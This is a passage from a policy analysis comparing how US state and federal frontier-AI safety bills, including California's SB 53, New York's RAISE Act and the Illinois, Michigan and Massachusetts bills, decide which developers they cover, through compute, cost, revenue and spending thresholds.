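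Critics of the change talked mostly about China. One of Lapowsky's sources said that the new text had "let China off the hook", and City & State reported that the cost test would have covered Chinese companies with lower revenue. The public figures do not support this for the companies they cover. MiniMax, Z.ai and DeepSeek each spent far less than $100 million on the final training runs for which figures exist. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so it would be in the upper tier if it trained a model above the compute threshold. The critics' point would apply to any future lab, Chinese or American, that spends more than $100 million on a model and earns little from it.

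The revenue test does not depend on profit, although City & State also wrote that it would exclude companies "making less profit". A lab with $600 million in sales is in the upper tier even if it loses $2 billion.

### The case for regulating companies

Three weeks after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. In it, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue against tests based on models and propose that laws on advanced AI apply instead to the companies that develop it. They suggest using a company's yearly spending, either on AI research and development or on computing, as the trigger.

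In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The model did better on many problems when it had more time to run, so its abilities no longer depended mainly on the computing used in training. One of the smaller versions that followed, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding a few months later, and was probably trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

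Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that training compute is getting harder to define. They ask whether a developer should count the computing used to generate artificial training data, and whether it should count a stretch of training twice if it failed and had to be repeated. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all that use might count as training. A covered model might also discover a better design, which the developer then uses to train a powerful model below the threshold. They accept that legislators could answer these questions, but worry that different states would answer them differently, so that the same model would be covered in one state and not in another. They also worry that companies would arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

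The last part of the argument is that some risks do not belong to any one model. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or a rival might steal an unpublished training method. Duties attached to individual models are poorly suited to these risks. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change too quickly for product-specific rules.

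One objection to company-based rules is that a company could build something dangerous without spending much. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want such rules to be the only ones, and they are concerned with the newest systems, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and come from five to ten American firms. That answers the objection for new abilities, but not for an ability that was expensive three years ago and is now cheap. A spending test would miss that ability, just as the cost test did.

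Spending is also hard to define. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending, for example, depends partly on a guess about how the company spread its costs over several years. A carmaker that spends heavily on software for self-driving cars could also be covered by a law about general-purpose models. Precision matters less when companies' spending is far apart. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024, and MiniMax's at $141 million over about a year. A threshold of $1 billion would separate them even if both estimates were wrong by half. A law could exclude the carmaker by counting only spending on general-purpose models, but that would bring back some of the definitions that the spending test was meant to avoid.

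A yearly figure would also not be available until late for a company in its first year of heavy spending. Legislators could address this by counting planned spending, much as New York's current definition includes a model that a company has only begun to train.

### Revenue as a substitute for spending

Under the amended RAISE Act, a company's revenue matters only once it has crossed the compute threshold, although the act looks like a step towards company-based regulation and puts the state's regulator of banks and insurers in charge. The questions about artificial data, repeated training and continuous learning therefore remain, and a company with $50 billion of revenue and a very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under the act. The signed text's $100 million total was closer to a spending test, though it counted only final training runs, which made up about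 a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing.

Revenue has practical advantages over compute cost. A company already has the figure in its accounts, and nobody has to choose between rental prices for different chips. The rule on affiliates stops a large group from avoiding the upper tier by training its models in a small subsidiary. A company also falls into the same tier in New York and California, which is what Tech:NYC argued for.

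The revenue test also serves the aim that Wiener and Gounardes usually gave for the cost test, which was to keep the burden on large companies and off start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz had objected that a young company could reach a $100 million cost threshold by spending its investors' money. Under the revenue test, such a company has only the lighter duties. It may not need that protection, because a lab that can spend $300 million on one training run can afford to write a safety framework.

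Revenue is a poor measure for preventing harm because a company earns it after the risk has begun. The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as releasing it. Yet only large frontier developers must have a plan for the risks of using their models internally and send the state summaries of those risks. Developers owe a transparency report only when they release a model. A lab below the revenue threshold that spends $1 billion on a model and keeps it for its own research therefore has almost no duties under the act except to report incidents and avoid misleading statements.

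New York could have covered that lab by placing a company in the upper tier if it passed either $500 million in revenue or some amount of spending on computing. A small group of companies would then have had fuller duties in New York than in California. This would have reduced the uniformity that Hochul and the industry wanted to protect, but a second state's law could have added the most by covering those companies. As Lapowsky points out, companies that meet the revenue test already had to follow California's rules, so copying the rules mainly gave New York's attorney general the power to punish the same companies.

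## Which other states took up the cost test, and which chose revenue?

After California's SB 1047 was vetoed, legislators in Massachusetts and Illinois filed bills in January and February 2025 that borrowed its $100 million cost test. New York's RAISE Act followed with the same test in March, and a Michigan bill did so in June. The Massachusetts, Illinois and Michigan bills did not become law. Illinois has since enacted the compute threshold with a revenue test, as California and New York have, and a Massachusetts committee has proposed the same combination.

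### A copy of SB 1047 in Massachusetts

Senator Barry Finegold filed S.37, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety*, in the Massachusetts Legislature on 17 January 2025, less than four months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill uses SB 1047's final thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million for a new model, and 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for fine-tuning a covered one. The dollar figures rise each year with consumer prices in Boston. Finegold also kept the shutdown requirement that New York's sponsors dropped.

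S.37 had no rule for distilled models. It defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model or a derivative of one. Training a new, smaller model on a covered model's answers would not have adjusted those weights, so the new model would have fallen outside the bill.

### Yearly spending in Illinois and Michigan

Representative Daniel Didech filed Illinois's HB 3506, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, on 7 February 2025. The original text had the simplest cost test of all these bills. It defined a developer as anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with computing that cost at least $100 million at "prevailing market prices of cloud computing". It set no compute threshold and did not specify which date's prices to use.

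HB 3506 seems to be based on California's SB 1047. Its definition of "employee" mentions "covered models and covered model derivatives", terms from the California bill that HB 3506 never defines.

Didech replaced the bill's whole text on 18 March. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), a "large developer" had to have developed a foundation model with at least $5 million of computing and, within the preceding 12 months, one or more foundation models with at least $100 million of computing in total. A House committee adopted the amendment and approved the bill by 7 votes to 4 on 20 March, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025). The bill went back to the Rules Committee on 11 April and had not moved by early 2026.

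Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced Michigan's *House Bill No. 4668* (Michigan Legislature, 2025) on 24 June 2025. It has the same two dollar figures and 12-month period, again without a compute threshold. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reported support from both parties. LegiPlex (2025), a bill-tracking service, lists a favourable committee report on 11 September and a further referral a week later, but nothing since. The duties were to begin on 1 January 2026, so legislators would now have to choose a new date.

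Opponents in Michigan objected to the state acting at all. The Michigan Chamber's *House panel considers sweeping bill to regulate AI* (2025) warned of conflicting state rules. The Mackinac Center's *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy handed and punitive regulatory approach* predicted that the bill would drive AI development out of Michigan, probably to Asia. That prediction is doubtful because the definition of a large developer does not depend on where the company is, so a company that moved its researchers to another state would still have met it.

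### Who copied whom

Michigan's HB 4668 is closer to an Illinois bill than to New York's RAISE Act, which Bloomberg Government called "similar legislation." It follows Didech's March amendment to the Illinois bill even in details that he tried to change three weeks later. The Illinois General Assembly published his second amendment, but the House never adopted it.

| Provision | Illinois, 18 March 2025 | Illinois, 8 April 2025 | Michigan, 24 June 2025 |
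|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reports | Every 90 days | Every 180 days | Every 90 days |
| Audit reports | The company publishes them | The company keeps them for the attorney general | The company publishes them |
| "Employee" includes contractors and unpaid advisers on critical risk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cost test | $5 million and $100 million | Same | Same |

Lightner's drafters therefore probably worked from the version that the Illinois committee had adopted, or from an earlier draft behind both bills.

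It is harder to tell whether Illinois took the two-part test from New York. The RAISE Act's original print also required a developer to have spent $5 million on one model and $100 million in total. The New York Assembly's version dates from 5 March, Didech's Illinois amendment from 18 March and the New York Senate's version from 27 March. If the two New York versions matched, as companion bills normally do, New York had the test 13 days before Illinois.

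That is little time to copy another state's bill, and much of the wording differs. Didech's bill concerns "critical risk" from "foundation models", while New York's concerned "critical harm" from "frontier models", and only Didech's limited the spending to 12 months. The sponsors may have shared advisers or a common draft. The $100 million figure itself appeared in Illinois 26 days before it appeared in New York.

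### What a 12-month test would have covered

A test that counts a year's spending on all foundation models gives different results from New York's test, which first required a single large model. The table assumes that every model is general-purpose and that none is distilled from another.

| What the company has trained | HB 3506 as introduced | HB 3506 as amended, and Michigan | RAISE Act as passed |
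|---|---|---|---|
| Three models this year, each with 1.2 × 10^26 operations at $90 million | No duties | Large developer | No duties |
| One model this year, with 8 × 10^25 operations at $130 million | Developer | Large developer | No duties |
| Thirty models this year at $4 million each | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| One model three years ago, with 2 × 10^26 operations at $150 million, and nothing since | Developer | No duties | Large developer |

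The yearly total closes one gap in New York's law because it combines the costs of the three $90 million models. The $5 million condition exempts a company that trains only small models, no matter how many it trains.

The last row shows the drawback of that approach. The law would stop covering a company 12 months after its last large model, even if millions of people were still using that model. Coverage could also start and stop from month to month, which fits badly with a duty to commission an audit every year. If a model took 18 months to develop, neither state's text specifies whether the whole cost counts when the company finishes it or only the part from the last 12 months.

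The bills also differed in which computing they counted. New York's B print counted only the cost of the final training run, while Illinois and Michigan referred to the computing power of the models that a company had "developed", which arguably includes experiments. Whether experiments counted would have determined whether the Chinese company MiniMax met the threshold, since its research and development computing passed $100 million in about a year although its final runs cost far less.

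Michigan priced computing when the developer used it, instead of when training began. Suppose a run uses 45 million chip-hours evenly over six months, while the hourly price rises steadily from $2 to $3:

cost at the starting price: 45 million × $2 = $90 million

cost at the prices during use: 45 million × $2.50 = $112.5 million

The run would meet Michigan's $100 million test but not New York's. Michigan's figure is closer to the market value of the computing, but a developer could not know it for certain in advance. Illinois used both methods in one definition, applying the price at the start of training to the $5 million condition and the price during use to the $100 million condition.

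Neither state had a separate rule for distilled models. A firm that distilled someone else's model would have had duties only if its own yearly spending reached $100 million. But for a company already over that threshold, both bills went further than New York's. The company's safety protocol had to cover its foundation models, except those it excluded as posing limited risk, so a $2 million distilled model could be covered. Its tests also had to account for the possibility that someone would use a model "to create another foundation model", which includes distillation.

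### A cost test joined by "or"

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced another Illinois bill, SB 3444, on 4 February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* at a compute cost above $100 million. The bill uses New York's term "compute cost" but omits New York's definition, so it is unclear which prices and training stages count. It also has no distillation rule.

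SB 1047 and the RAISE Act joined their compute and cost limits with "and", so they didn't cover a model below either one. SB 3444 requires a model to exceed only one limit, so a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations at $90 million is a frontier model, and so is one with 8 × 10^25 operations at $130 million. This broader definition would make the bill's liability protection available for more models. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harm unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

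The wider definition therefore helped developers. It also reversed the usual purpose of a threshold, because a start-up whose model fell below both limits would have kept its ordinary liability while the largest companies could escape theirs. A company could also qualify by complying with another state's substantially similar framework. The bill returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*.

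### Massachusetts replaces its bill

A Massachusetts committee filed a replacement for Finegold's bill on 8 October 2025, nine days after Newsom signed SB 53. The Massachusetts Legislature (2025) printed it as S.2630, under the same title as S.37. Like SB 53, the new text defines a frontier model by the compute threshold and a large frontier developer by the revenue test. It drops the cost test, the inflation adjustment and the separate threshold for fine-tuned models, and its definitions include no replacement for them that covers distilled models.

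The committee replaced nearly all of S.37, including the shutdown requirement and the yearly independent investigation, with the lighter duties of SB 53, which California's governor had just signed. The cross-references even keep the Californian term "subdivision." The revenue test replaced S.37's cost test as part of this larger change.

S.2630 contains a useful list of standards for judging such a test. Each year from 2027, the attorney general would recommend whether to update the definitions, considering how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can check it.

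| Test | Can a developer tell before training? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | Yes, from its plans | Fairly, once the counting rules are settled | Rarely, because few developers publish the figure |
| New York's cost test | Only as an estimate of chip-hours | No, because "average" prices are disputable | Prices yes, chip-hours rarely |
| Revenue test | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes, apart from tracing affiliates | Yes for listed companies, less easily for private ones |

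Revenue does best on these three standards, but they cover only how well a test works in practice. A test based on a company's number of employees would also do well on all three, yet it would not measure anything about the company's models.

### Illinois enacts the revenue test

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Senate-approved definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and the same $500 million revenue threshold as California. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same thresholds for the signed act. The act again has no rule for distilled models, so a new one counts only if its own training exceeds the compute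 threshold.

The present text of Illinois's SB 315 was almost certainly written after California's SB 53 became law, although BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* (2025) gives the bill's introduction as 24 January 2025, eight months before that. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's Senate sponsor, filed a separate bill with the same title in February 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). That bill stopped moving on 22 May, the day after SB 315 passed to the House. She probably used SB 315, the older bill, as a vehicle for the newer text. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) also describes the California and New York laws as models for the Illinois law.

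The wording supports that. The thresholds are California's, while the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the disclosure statement that large developers must file resemble New York's. The new audit duty has an older source. The auditor must assess a company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", and the lead auditor must sign the results. S.37 has nearly the same passage, in the part of the bill that was based on SB 1047. Illinois therefore brought back the audit requirement from the earlier bills but left out their cost test.

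Illinois changed California's wording in a way that could matter to new developers. California and New York cover a person who has started training and "intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. Illinois covers a person who "initiates the training of" a frontier model but leaves out "intends to use." A company halfway through its first large run could argue that it has not yet used 10^26 operations and so has no frontier model. The better reading is that starting the run is enough, since "initiates" would otherwise have no effect.

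The act's $500 million threshold applies to the annual revenue of the developer and its affiliates, from any source. A company with $20 billion of revenue is therefore in the upper tier even if its only frontier model earns nothing. Capitol News Illinois instead describes the act as covering models "that generate more than $500 million in annual revenue".

### Revenue or spending

Massachusetts returned to the subject in July 2026, when the House took up an economic development bill and Representative Cusack proposed adding an AI chapter to it. *Amendment #166 to H5562* keeps the compute threshold but puts a frontier developer in the upper tier if, in the preceding calendar year, it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in "AI-derived revenue" or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

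This would cover most of the companies that the revenue test misses. A lab with $5 million of revenue that spends $1.2 billion developing a model is in the lower tier in California, New York and Illinois, but would be in the upper tier under Cusack's amendment. A lab that spends $300 million would still be in the lower tier everywhere.

The amendment's revenue condition is narrower than California's because it counts only AI-derived revenue. If a retailer with $20 billion of sales and $100 million of AI revenue trained a frontier model, it would enter the upper tier in the three states with laws. Under the amendment, it would not unless its research spending passed $1 billion. Cusack's definitions do not explain what counts as AI-derived. If an advertising company uses an AI system to choose which advertisements to show, almost none or nearly all of its revenue could count.

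CCIA and SIIA (2026), two technology trade groups, opposed the amendment because of its audit requirements. The House passed its version of the wider bill by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (2026). The Senate's version also included a chapter on catastrophic risk from AI, and senators were still proposing changes to that chapter on 23 July, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). None of this was law at that point.

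### The bills side by side

The table includes California and New York for comparison. The compute line is more than 10^26 operations wherever it appears.

| Bill or law | Compute line | Cost test | Revenue test | Distillation rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts S.37, January 2025 | Yes | More than $100 million for the model | None | None; separate threshold for fine-tuning | Replaced by S.2630 |
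| Illinois HB 3506 as introduced, February 2025 | No | At least $100 million for one model | None | Only as a risk to test for | Replaced by amendment |
| Illinois HB 3506 as amended, March 2025 | No | At least $5 million for one model and $100 million in 12 months | None | Only as a risk to test for | In the Rules Committee since April 2025 |
| Michigan HB 4668, June 2025 | No | Same as amended HB 3506 | None | Only as a risk to test for | No listed action since September 2025 |
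| New York's RAISE Act as signed, December 2025 | Yes | More than $100 million for the model | None | Covered above $5 million | Replaced by the 2026 amendment |
| Illinois SB 3444, February 2026 | Yes, or the cost test | More than $100 million for the model | None | None | Returned to the Assignments Committee, May 2026 |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | Yes | None | More than $500 million | None | In force |
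| Massachusetts S.2630, October 2025 | Yes | None | More than $500 million | None | Reported by committee |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Yes | None | More than $500 million | None | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Yes | None | More than $500 million | None | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Massachusetts Amendment 166, July 2026 | Yes | None; more than $1 billion of yearly AI research and development is an alternative to revenue | More than $500 million from AI | None | Proposed |

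Other states have considered bills on AI safety, including Minnesota, so the table is not a complete list.

### Is there now a national standard?

The dates suggest that the revenue test spread because SB 53 became law. HB 3506 had stalled five months before Newsom signed SB 53, and Michigan's bill has no listed action after the week of 18 September, so legislators never chose directly between either bill and the revenue test. Once California had a statute, legislators elsewhere could copy a text that a governor had signed and companies were preparing to follow. Even Didech changed his terminology, referring to "large frontier developers" in his 2026 Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

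Massachusetts and New York took the revenue test from SB 53 along with the rest of the bill. None of this is evidence that legislators compared the two tests and found revenue better.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the laws of California, New York and Illinois have set a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their leading models in those states as well as elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. A company is unlikely to withdraw from three large markets, and a safety framework it publishes online for one state can be read in all of them.

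The three laws use the same compute threshold and revenue test to decide who has duties, so a company normally falls in the same tier under each. A fourth state that copied them would extend these duties to few additional companies, if any.

The laws differ more in what they require those companies to do. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Only Illinois requires yearly audits, starting in 2028. New York and Illinois each require their own filings and fees. A company could meet all of these requirements by following the strictest rule on each point, but then any new state could raise the national standard without the other states' agreement.

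The thresholds could also come to differ, because each state reviews its own. The Illinois agency can recommend changes starting in 2029, after California's and New York's first reviews. Massachusetts has already considered a different test for the upper tier. If it adopted Amendment 166, only Massachusetts would require a lab with large spending and little revenue to write a safety framework. People in other states would also benefit because the framework would be public, but only Massachusetts could punish the lab for ignoring it.

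### The federal proposals

Congress could replace this arrangement with its own standard. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, prepared a discussion draft dated 2 June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). On 23 July they introduced H.R. 9925, *The FRONTIER Act*, which turns one part of that draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and a referral to two House committees.

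The bill's duties vary with the size of the developer, and its sponsors want uniform rules in place of a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The June draft reportedly uses a threshold of $500 million in revenue, like the three state laws. H.R. 9925 reportedly combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $1 billion in spending on AI development. The thresholds for both federal texts come from second-hand reports, so anyone relying on them should first check the definitions in the official texts.

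A test of development spending may sound like a return to New York's cost test, but the two measure different things.

| | New York's compute cost | A test of yearly development spending |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | One model, then the company's total for such models | The company |
| What counts | Computing for the final training run | Potentially also experiments, failed runs, data and researchers' pay |
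| Prices | Average cloud prices | What the company actually spent |
| Period | No limit | One year |

Despite the tenfold difference between $100 million and $1 billion, the two thresholds can be close in practice. Epoch AI's estimates of how companies divide their research and development computing give a rough conversion. If final runs take 9.6 percent of the total, as at OpenAI in 2024, then:

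$100 million ÷ 0.096 ≈ $1.04 billion

| Spending pattern | Share going to final runs | Total computing at which final runs reach $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | $1.04 billion |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | $813 million |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | $442 million |

A company that divided its computing as MiniMax did would have passed $100 million on final runs long before it reached $1 billion of development computing, so the spending test would be more lenient for it. The conversion is inexact because salaries and data may count towards development spending, in which case the company would reach $1 billion sooner. New York also required a single model costing more than $100 million, whereas these shares cover all of a company's final runs.

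The spending test is harder to avoid by changing how a model is trained. A developer that moved work from the final run into experiments or synthetic data would have lowered its compute cost under New York's test, but its yearly spending would stay about the same. The spending test would also cover a lab that had spent heavily before earning anything. However, its result can depend on the accounting method. A company that buys $3 billion of chips to use over five years might report all $3 billion in the first year or $600 million each year, and only the first method would take it past $1 billion. New York avoided that problem by using rental prices to calculate compute cost.

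A federal definition could also influence the states without overriding them. Massachusetts's S.2630 would have the attorney general recommend aligning the state's definitions with federal ones where that suits the law's purposes. Illinois would let developers comply by following a designated federal law if that law's reporting and audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's.
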